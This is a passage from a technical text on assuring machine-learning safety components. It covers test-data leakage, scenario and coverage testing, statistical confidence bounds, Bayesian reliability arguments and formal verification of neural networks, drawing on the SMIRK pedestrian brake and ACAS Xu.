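The control network cannot recognise a place, so its loss indicates roughly how much the change of training data matters on its own. For DiffusionDrive, the difference was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive failed completely rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, and this should concern a certifier more than the average does.

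Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found that DrivoR scored no worse on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. But when Poh and colleagues repeated this on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test whether the drop also occurs in re-rendered scenes, so both findings may be right.

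*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how developers can search for near-duplicate images by comparing compact fingerprints of them. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes deliberately leaking some test data into training to detect existing leakage. Leaking 10–20% raised the scores sharply on a clean split, but never by more than 5% on a split that already leaked. A small rise doesn't prove leakage, though, because a network that already scores 99% has little room to improve.

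The best way to split the data depends on what will be new in use. Developers should split by place if a car will drive on unfamiliar roads, and by patient and hospital for a diagnostic system. SMIRK's split by figure tests the system on unfamiliar pedestrians, but the simulated background barely varies apart from the clouds. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on a different country road.

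Developers can also leak information by looking at test results and adjusting the network until the results improve. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network led SMIRK's final tests, which gave some protection against this. Language models have a related problem when test questions appear in their training text.

### Counting combinations

A simplified version of SMIRK's operating domain might have five distances, four headings, three speeds and six appearances, which make 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 360 combinations. A simulator can run all of them, but ten characteristics with four values each would make more than a million. Testers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different characteristics appears in at least one test.

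The simplified domain has 119 such pairs, and each test covers six of them at once. At least 30 tests are necessary because each of the six appearances must occur at each of the five distances. The following set shows that 30 are also enough:

| | 10 m | 25 m | 40 m | 60 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, casual | towards, walks | away, runs | from left, jogs | from right, walks | towards, runs |
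| Man, business casual | away, jogs | from left, walks | from right, runs | towards, jogs | away, walks |
| Man, suit | from left, runs | from right, jogs | towards, walks | away, runs | from left, jogs |
| Woman, suit | from right, walks | towards, runs | away, jogs | from left, walks | from right, runs |
| Child | towards, jogs | away, walks | from left, runs | from right, jogs | towards, walks |
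| Road worker | away, runs | from left, jogs | from right, walks | towards, runs | away, jogs |

Pairwise testing works for failures caused by one condition or two together, but it can miss failures that need three. This set includes a child running, a child coming towards the car, and other people running towards the car, but no child running towards the car. There are 342 combinations of three values, and 30 tests can cover at most 120 of them. Covering them all would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests. The method also doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, such as wheelchairs or dusk.

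To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues chose six characteristics, which give 2,430 combinations, and used a software tool to reduce these to 25 scenarios. These cannot provide the complete pairwise coverage that the team reports, because six appearances and five headings alone require 30 scenarios. The team published the list, so readers can check that it contains only 21 of these 30 pairs. In the only scenario with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, a woman in a suit starts running from 20 metres away while the car travels at 16 metres per second. SMIRK brakes but hits her at almost full speed. Some combinations can never lead to a collision, but the list also omits a child walking down the middle of the road towards the car, which could lead to one.

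### Ways to choose test cases

**Random sampling from expected use** is the only one of these methods that directly supports estimating how often the system will fail in use. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of cases and how well they match real use. Rare dangers seldom appear in such a sample. If a child runs into the road in 1 in 1,000 encounters, a random sample of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including no such case. Agogino and colleagues consider sampling potentially sufficient where a failure would do little harm, but generally insufficient for a well-trained component.

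A single failure rate can also hide weak spots. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, such as the eight combinations of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. It estimates reliability for each situation and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. Applying this method to a detector for people and vehicles revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that the single rate had hidden.

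Scenario lists contain test cases based on known hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. They show how the system handled each hazard, and developers can repeat them for every new version. The pass rate does not estimate the failure rate in use, because dangerous scenarios are more common on the list than in use. Developers may also tune the system to a list they know.

**Boundary cases** have one or more characteristics at the limits of the operating domain. SMIRK's domain includes pedestrians who run at almost 15 km/h, but the fastest pedestrian in the 25 scenarios runs at about 11 km/h (3 m/s). The team also ran each scenario with random changes of up to 10%, which raises the top speed to about 12 km/h at most. Boundary tests are most convincing for conventional code, where a line such as "if the distance is below 80" changes the behaviour exactly at the limit.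 They are less convincing for a neural network, which may work at 10 and 80 metres and still fail at 45.

**Small perturbations** are changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as slightly different brightness or a little noise. Testing with them can show that the network is stable near the images tested. But a network that recognises a man in a suit despite added noise may still miss a road worker. Testers try only some of the possible changes, whereas a mathematical proof can sometimes cover all changes up to a given size.

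**Automated search** looks for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It typically receives a reward for bringing the system closer to failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, so over many runs it learns to produce plausible accidents. Agogino and colleagues recommend the method partly because the search works from high-level requirements, independently of the developers' ideas about where the system is weak.

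A failure found by a search algorithm proves that the system can fail, and developers can replay it and fix the cause. But the number of failures found is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures. If it finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have been too short, so the record should include the number of runs and the permitted disturbances. Running the same search on a version with a known fault also helps, because it tests whether the search can find that fault. Borg and colleagues used systematic grids instead and left search for later work. They consider grids a necessary starting point for a safety argument, which seems right, because a reviewer can see what a grid covers.

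### When simulator results count

All of these methods are cheaper and safer to use in a simulator than on a road. Guidance from the University of York allows testing in a simulator, on the real system or on both, but warns that the necessary assumptions about the environment are hard to specify and verify. Agogino and colleagues also require separate confirmation that a scenario's assumptions are valid.

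For a real car, developers would need to show that the simulator is accurate wherever its accuracy affects the result, such as in braking. In one of SMIRK's tests, the car starts at 15 metres per second and comes within one metre of the pedestrian. A car that decelerates at 8 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres to stop from this speed, and one that decelerates at 7 m/s² needs 16.1 metres. If the simulator assumed 8 m/s² and the real brakes achieved only 7 m/s², a test that SMIRK passed would end in a collision on the road.

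Sensors are harder to check. Borg and colleagues gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and gave all the basic shapes a simple spherical one. They acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. Their camera images are also limited to what the developers put in them. The tests show that SMIRK does not brake for cones and pyramids, but real roads also have dogs, shadows and advertising posters showing people.

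The most direct evidence is a comparison of matching scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. The network should fail in the same cases in both, since its average scores could be similar even if it missed children in the simulator and road workers on the track. The comparison supports only the conditions it covers, so a simulator that developers checked in daylight needs another check before its night-time results can be used as evidence. The record should also state the simulator version, as an update may change the images.

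### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures a test set by what happens inside the network. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

For instance, if one image activates neurons 1 to 4 in a network of ten and another activates neurons 3 to 6, the coverage is 60%.

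*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage to replace code coverage, which reveals little about a network. Supporters hoped that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so there seemed to be plenty left to explore. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the many variants that followed. One divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six such measures to help developers judge whether their tests are adequate.

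Neuron coverage is useful for that purpose only if higher coverage means better tests, and several experiments suggest that it does not. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test sets with increasing neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural, and led the network to give a narrower range of answers. An artificial image can activate rarely used neurons without resembling anything a camera would record.

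Earlier studies reported that tests with high coverage found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers another explanation. The test generators were searching for adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately changed to fool the network, and this search probably found the faults whether or not coverage increased.

The evidence that coverage helps developers build better networks is also weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports its result in its title. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examined whether retraining on inputs that raise coverage improves a network as much as established adversarial training does. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*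 (2022) replicated that study and added a larger model and a data set of higher-resolution images. It confirmed that methods guided by coverage are less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate how to change an image so that the network gets it wrong.

Newer measures also have problems. NLC, a leading one, had performed well in experiments, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise it because its score can fall when testers add a test and depends on the order in which they run the tests. A certifier could hardly set a minimum score on such a measure, since developers might reach it by reordering or deleting tests.

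Most of this research concerns image classifiers and artificially generated tests, but it gives certifiers enough reason not to accept high coverage as evidence that the tests are sufficient. Agogino and colleagues describe an alternative that extracts rules from the trained network and checks how many of them the tests exercise. Each rule links a pattern of neuron activity to an output, and such rules are easier to interpret than single neurons.

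### Deciding whether an output is right

A test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output was correct. Software testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. SMIRK's simulator serves as an oracle because it records where the pedestrian was and whether the car hit anyone, so the team could vary the scenarios at random and still know the right result. If the team used a million unlabelled images from real roads instead, somebody would have to label each one. For some tasks, even experts cannot name a single correct answer. For example, two careful drivers may steer slightly differently through the same bend.

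One way to test a network without labelled inputs is to give the same input to several networks, as *DeepXplore* does. Any disagreement means at least one network is wrong, but the comparison misses mistakes that all of them make. Agogino and colleagues suggest using rules extracted from the network as oracles for unlabelled inputs. This can reveal inconsistent behaviour, but the rules may repeat the network's errors because they come from what it learned.

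Metamorphic testing compares a network's outputs on related inputs. The tester does not need to know the correct output for either input, only how the two outputs should be related. DeepTest, a tool from 2018, applies this to self-driving cars by transforming road images and checking whether the network's output changes in a way it should not.

For SMIRK, a tester could mirror a 752-pixel-wide image from left to right. If the network draws a box around a pedestrian from pixel 200 to pixel 240 in the original, it should draw a box from pixel 512 to pixel 552 in the mirrored image, give or take a few pixels. If it detects no pedestrian there, at least one of the two results is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without labelling anything. Testing on very large collections of unlabelled images therefore becomes practical.

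The tester must choose the relation carefully. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian on an empty road should not change the network's answer, but mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right", so the answer should change. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than finding the pedestrian, because a network that misses the pedestrian in both images still satisfies the relation. Developers therefore still need some images with reliable labels.

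## Computing what a test result shows

Suppose an emergency brake is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In one test it misses 5 out of 100, and in another it misses 50 out of 1,000. The observed miss rate is 5% both times, but only the larger test shows with 95% confidence that the brake meets the requirement.

### From a count of misses to a confidence bound

A small test can easily go well by luck. A brake that misses 7% of pedestrians in the long run will miss 5% or fewer in 29% of tests with 100 pedestrians, but in less than 1% of tests with 1,000.

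The exact binomial method uses such probabilities to calculate a confidence bound, the worst miss rate still compatible with the result. For k misses in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of just 5%:

sum over i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of n. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) solves the equation. For 5 misses in 100 trials, the bound is 10.2%, so the brake fails the 7% requirement. For 50 misses in 1,000 trials, the bound is 6.3%, so the brake passes.

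The 95% means that a brake whose true miss rate is above the limit will pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a brake that passed has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the brake met the limit.

If there are no misses, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the number of trials needed is

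n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 42 trials for a limit of 7% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer.

The smallest possible test is risky for the developers, because a single miss means the brake fails. The table shows what happens to a brake that deserves to pass because its true miss rate is 5%.

| Independent trials | Most misses allowed for a 7% limit | Chance that the 5% brake passes |
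|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 12% |
| 100 | 2 | 12% |
| 500 | 25 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 83% |

### When 1,000 images are worth 95

All these numbers assume independent trials, but misses in consecutive video frames tend to cluster. Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula:

effective number = number of frames / (1 + (frames per video − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the results within a video are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the same). For 50 videos of 20 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of frames is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95. The 50 misses in 1,000 frames then give about as much evidence as 5 misses in 95 independent frames, so the bound rises above 10% and the brake no longer passes.

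Longer videos hardly help. With 200 frames from each of the same 50 videos, the testers would have 10,000 frames but an effective number of only about 100. Taking 20 frames from each of 500 videos would give the same total but an effective number of about 950. If the testers do not know the correlation, they can treat each video as a single trial and count it as a failure if the system missed the pedestrian for too long.

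### SMIRK's results

Borg and colleagues report results for an internal test on 139,526 images and for the final verification on 208,884. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the pedestrian detector alone, and the figure after it includes the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
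| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test tables | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |
| Largest position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

The remaining requirement was a speed of at least 10 images per second. The slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds, a rate of about 19 per second.

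Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but the pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections in both tests. Rather than retrain it, the team relied on the anomaly detector to reject the cones, spheres and pyramids that the pedestrian detector had mistaken for people. This is legitimate because the requirement applies to the whole component and the team had designed the anomaly detector for this purpose. However, the anomaly detector also caused most of the misses within 80 metres in the final test. The team does not discuss the other shortfall, which is that the 2.3% of sequences exceeds the specified limit of 1%.

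The limit on false detections is also easier to meet than it looks, because about 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian, leaving few opportunities for a false alarm. Only about 5,880 images had no pedestrian within 80 metres, and the detector alone reported one in roughly 300 of them, or about 5%. On a road where most objects ahead are not pedestrians, the rate per image would be much higher than 0.21%.

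With the anomaly detector switched on, no shape got through. But the shapes in the verification data come from only 40 recordings, and zero failures in 40 independent trials give an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate. The shapes are also all cubes or pyramids.

In the system tests, the team ran the complete braking system in the simulator. SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, it slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The team counts both collisions as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK starts to brake. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes. The scenarios are not a random sample of real encounters, but even if they were, the upper bounds would be 11% for failing to brake and 21% for ghost braking. The tests are good evidence that the parts work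 together, but there are too few to establish a failure rate.

### Averages that hide a weak group

SMIRK's overall miss rate of 3.2% within 50 metres is well below the limit of 7%. For pedestrians at the edge of the image, who are only partly in view, the rate was about 22% (226 of 1,031). It was 24% in the internal test. These images are too small a share of the data to affect the average much.

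Before the team added the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed 165 of these partly visible pedestrians, and the number it missed within 50 metres was also 165. The two counts probably cover the same images, in which case all of those close-range misses involved somebody partly out of view. Borg and colleagues log the weakness as erroneous behaviour but call it expected, since detectors are known to struggle with hidden pedestrians. This seems too lenient given their own requirement that the component must perform as required in all situations within the operating domain. The danger of a miss depends on whether the pedestrian is leaving or entering the picture, and the published rate combines the two.

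SMIRK did better with children, missing 0.8% of those within 50 metres. It missed 24% of those beyond 80 metres, but the numerical limits no longer apply at that distance.

An average can hide a weak group even in a large test. Herd and colleagues examined a detector that found 65% of the roughly 24,650 people in a set of real driving images. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 out of 22. If those 22 cases were independent, the upper bound on the share it finds in such fog would be about 42%, so even this small sample shows a weakness. But to show that a detector misses no more than 7% of people in fog, developers need at least 42 trials in fog without a miss, and as many again for every other group with its own requirement.

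### Using the same test images again

The 5% chance of a false pass applies to one test of one version. If developers test 20 versions, each on new images, and every version misses slightly more than 7% of pedestrians, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). They may then release a version that passed by chance.

If testers fix the 20 versions in advance, they can compensate by allowing each only a 0.25% chance of a false pass. Each version must then complete 83 trials without a miss, up from 42. If they use each result to improve the next version, this correction is no longer reliable and they need new images for the final test. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good causes a similar problem, so testers should fix the number of trials beforehand.

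SMIRK's pedestrian detector shows how an error rate can rise on new images. The team set the detector's confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a pedestrian, so that the false detection rate on the development images stayed at 0.1%. With the same threshold, the rate was four times as high in the internal test and twice as high in verification, partly because the development images contained only one kind of shape, a cylinder.

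### Doubts that more images cannot remove

A bound computed from test results applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic brake misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk. If 5% of the test images show dusk, the overall miss rate in the test is 2.9%. If 30% of real encounters happen at dusk, the miss rate in use is 7.4%, so the brake can meet a limit in the test and exceed it in use.

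*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), by Burton and Herd, separates this kind of doubt from statistical uncertainty on a four-level scale. The first and lowest level is chance variation in results. The second concerns how precisely the evidence determines a probability, which a confidence bound can express. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether SMIRK's simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough. At the fourth, people understand the situation too poorly to make any reliable quantitative statements.

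Another ten million simulated images would narrow SMIRK's confidence bounds without making the simulator more realistic. Burton and Herd conclude that developers need qualitative arguments as well as numbers, and must keep refining both after the system enters service.

Later work by the same group tries to express some of this doubt in numbers. Burton, Herd and Zacchi applied subjective logic to quantitative safety requirements in 2024, and Herd and colleagues use it in CUBICS. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, CUBICS calculates

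belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The system found 5 people in fog and missed 17, which gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.08. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives an expected detection rate of 25%, compared with the observed 23%. There was only one case of a truck on a foggy night, which the system missed, so the uncertainty for that condition was 0.67.

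Unlike a bare percentage, this formula lets a reviewer see where data are scarce. But its uncertainty depends only on the number of cases. Ten thousand images from a poor simulator would reduce it to 0.0002 unless an assessor judged them less relevant and gave them less weight.

### Failures too rare to test for

Even perfectly representative tests take too long to show that failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

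*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during ten hours of operation. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Developers could instead try to predict the future failure rate from how it falls as they repair faults. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed faults. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

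Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one in ten billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment, since joint failures would also be too rare for testers to observe. Independence seems no safer to assume for two neural networks trained on similar images.

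Faster testing helps some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight control computer would not benefit, because it already handles ten or more inputs a second. An emergency brake benefits more because it rarely has to act and a simulator can produce one encounter after another.

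The earlier example of a tolerable risk shows how much testing this can save. The limit of one pedestrian collision in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours of driving to demonstrate directly. But the brake was allowed to fail in up to 1% of the encounters in which the driver did not react, and 299 independent encounters without a failure are enough to show that it meets this requirement. The saving depends on the other figures in the derivation, such as how often drivers fail to react, and on how realistic the encounters are.

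Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's. They argue that the most demanding reliability requirements are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, more often for demonstrating the reliability than for achieving it. A system may therefore be reliable enough even if no one can prove it by testing.

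*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. However, another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

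A car that is only somewhat safer than human drivers has to drive many more miles to show it. If its true death rate is 20% lower, it has to drive about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, before the upper bound on its estimated death rate falls to the human rate. Large fleets can drive that far in service, but a certifier who has to decide before the first car is sold won't have those data.

### Adding what people knew before the test

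RAND's calculation does not use evidence from careful design, simulator tests or a good record elsewhere, but Bayesian methods can. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that these methods treat the unknown failure probability as a random variable. The assessor first describes it with a prior, a probability distribution based on earlier evidence, and then updates the prior with the test results.

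A complete prior needs a probability for every possible range of failure rates, which is more than any assessor can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and calculates with the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports an example in which this method needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million.

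A simple set of beliefs that leads to the same figure shows how the method works. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any driving, that the cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly one hundredth of the human rate. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a test would expose much worse cars more quickly. The probability of driving 69 million miles without a death is about 99% at the better rate and 47% at the worse one. After such a drive, the assessor's confidence that the cars are no worse than people is

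(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 95%

An obvious objection is that the prior does most of the work. The assessor was already 90% sure, and 69 million miles added only five percentage points. The same calculation with other starting points shows how sensitive the result is:

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
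| 75% | 171 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at 50% saves almost no testing compared with RAND, while one who starts at 95% need not test at all. The objection is therefore right about very rare failures, but it matters much less when data are plentiful. In CUBICS, switching from a pessimistic to an optimistic prior raised the expected detection rate from 22% to 28% for the 22 people in fog, but changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points for the 4,242 people in clear daylight.

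A prior that looks neutral does not avoid the problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will complete its next 46 tasks without a failure. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough, because (4,602 + 1) / (4,602 + 46 + 1) is 99%. The same formula gives only a 50% chance that the program will complete its next 4,603 tasks without a failure.

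Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches these probabilities, the program must complete 46,861 tasks without a failure, about ten times as many as with the uniform prior. Most of the apparent strength of the original result came from details of the uniform prior that nobody had justified.

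If the assessor in the driving example has stated only the one belief and a car kills somebody during the test, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. This is because the assessor's 90% could all be belief that the cars never cause a death, which the accident rules out. Salako and Muhammad find the same effect in their predictions and defend it. They think an assessor who wants to avoid it needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

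Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep a failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, as developers might prefer. If the failure is kept in the count, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 to 9,229 tasks with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one.

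These calculations again assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be correlated.

Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that priors will strongly influence any claim of ultra-high reliability, and call for work on when such priors are justified. Possible grounds they mention are successful use in other environments, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. These grounds are harder to use for a neural network, because its code shows little of what it learned and retraining can change its behaviour. A certifier given such a calculation should ask what evidence supports the starting figure of 90%, and whether the system would still pass if that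 figure were 50%.

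## Proving properties mathematically

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof covers every input in a stated region, so it needs no confidence level. However, it concerns one precisely defined property, and it holds only under stated assumptions, such as exact arithmetic.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

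output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An input of 0.6 gives 0.6 + 0, and an input of −0.6 gives 0 + 0.6, so the output is the size of x without its sign. (Katz and colleagues describe it as identical to x, which is true only if x is not negative.)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5 for any x between −1 and 1. Testing 1,000 values of x would show only that those 1,000 outputs comply. A proof can start from the fact that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which is impossible since one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1.

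Splitting the interval solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the second is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which proves the limit for all infinitely many inputs.

Bounding each neuron with a straight line gives the same result without splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves an upper bound of 1. Lines give a tighter bound than intervals here because they preserve both neurons' dependence on the same x.

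If the limit were 0.8, no method could prove it. The input 0.9 would be a counterexample.

### How verification tools work

Verification tools search the input region for an input that violates the property. They return a proof that there is none, a counterexample, or no answer within the time allowed. If there is no answer, the property is neither proved nor disproved, however long the tool ran.

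One approach, constraint solving, is to write the network as a set of equations, add the condition for a violation and look for a solution. The search is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool, Reluplex, saves work by letting a trial solution break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing it. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after several repairs fail. In their experiments, splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

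Bound propagation carries intervals or lines through the network layer by layer, as in the example. It is fast, but the bounds usually get looser with every layer. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, either by dividing the input region or by fixing a neuron as on or off, and computes new bounds for each part. The best current tools do this for many parts at once on graphics processors.

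### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

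Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in 2017. For example, they proved that 42 networks never output the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Of the 171 combinations of property and network they tried, they proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five.

All but one of the counterexamples concerned the same property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later accepted this behaviour, which means the fault was in the property. The remaining counterexample confirmed that one network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

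The proofs of the first property took 2.7 hours per network on average, and the tool failed on four networks. The ten properties later became a standard benchmark. In the 2026 competition for verification tools, three tools each decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

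### Local and global robustness

Engineers can state useful properties of ACAS Xu directly because its inputs are physical quantities. They cannot do this with image pixels, so for image networks they usually prove local robustness, which means that every image within a given distance of a particular image gets the same label. A distance of 1/255 typically means that each brightness value can change by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

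Robustness is harder to prove over larger regions. At one of the five ACAS Xu inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took six seconds for a radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. At another, they proved robustness for a radius of 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. A proof of local robustness also does not show that the label is right. If a detector misses the road worker in the original image, the proof shows that it also misses him in every image within the radius.

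A network is globally robust if any two inputs that are close together produce output scores that are close together. The definition must use scores rather than labels because any network that assigns more than one label has a boundary where nearby inputs get different labels. Katz and colleagues checked global robustness by comparing two copies of the same network, but succeeded only on small networks.

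A cheaper method starts from a single number for the whole network, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the lead of the winning label over another label can shrink as the input changes. The label is safe from any change up to size ε if

lead > L × ε

If "pedestrian" leads by 3 and L is 8, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the label stays the same. Size means the overall distance between two images, not the largest change to a single pixel. The check takes milliseconds per image. But because L must be valid everywhere, it is larger than necessary in most places, so some robust images fail the check.

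### What the tools can prove in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It decided 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. Parameters are the weights and other numbers set during training.

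| Networks | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot questions | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
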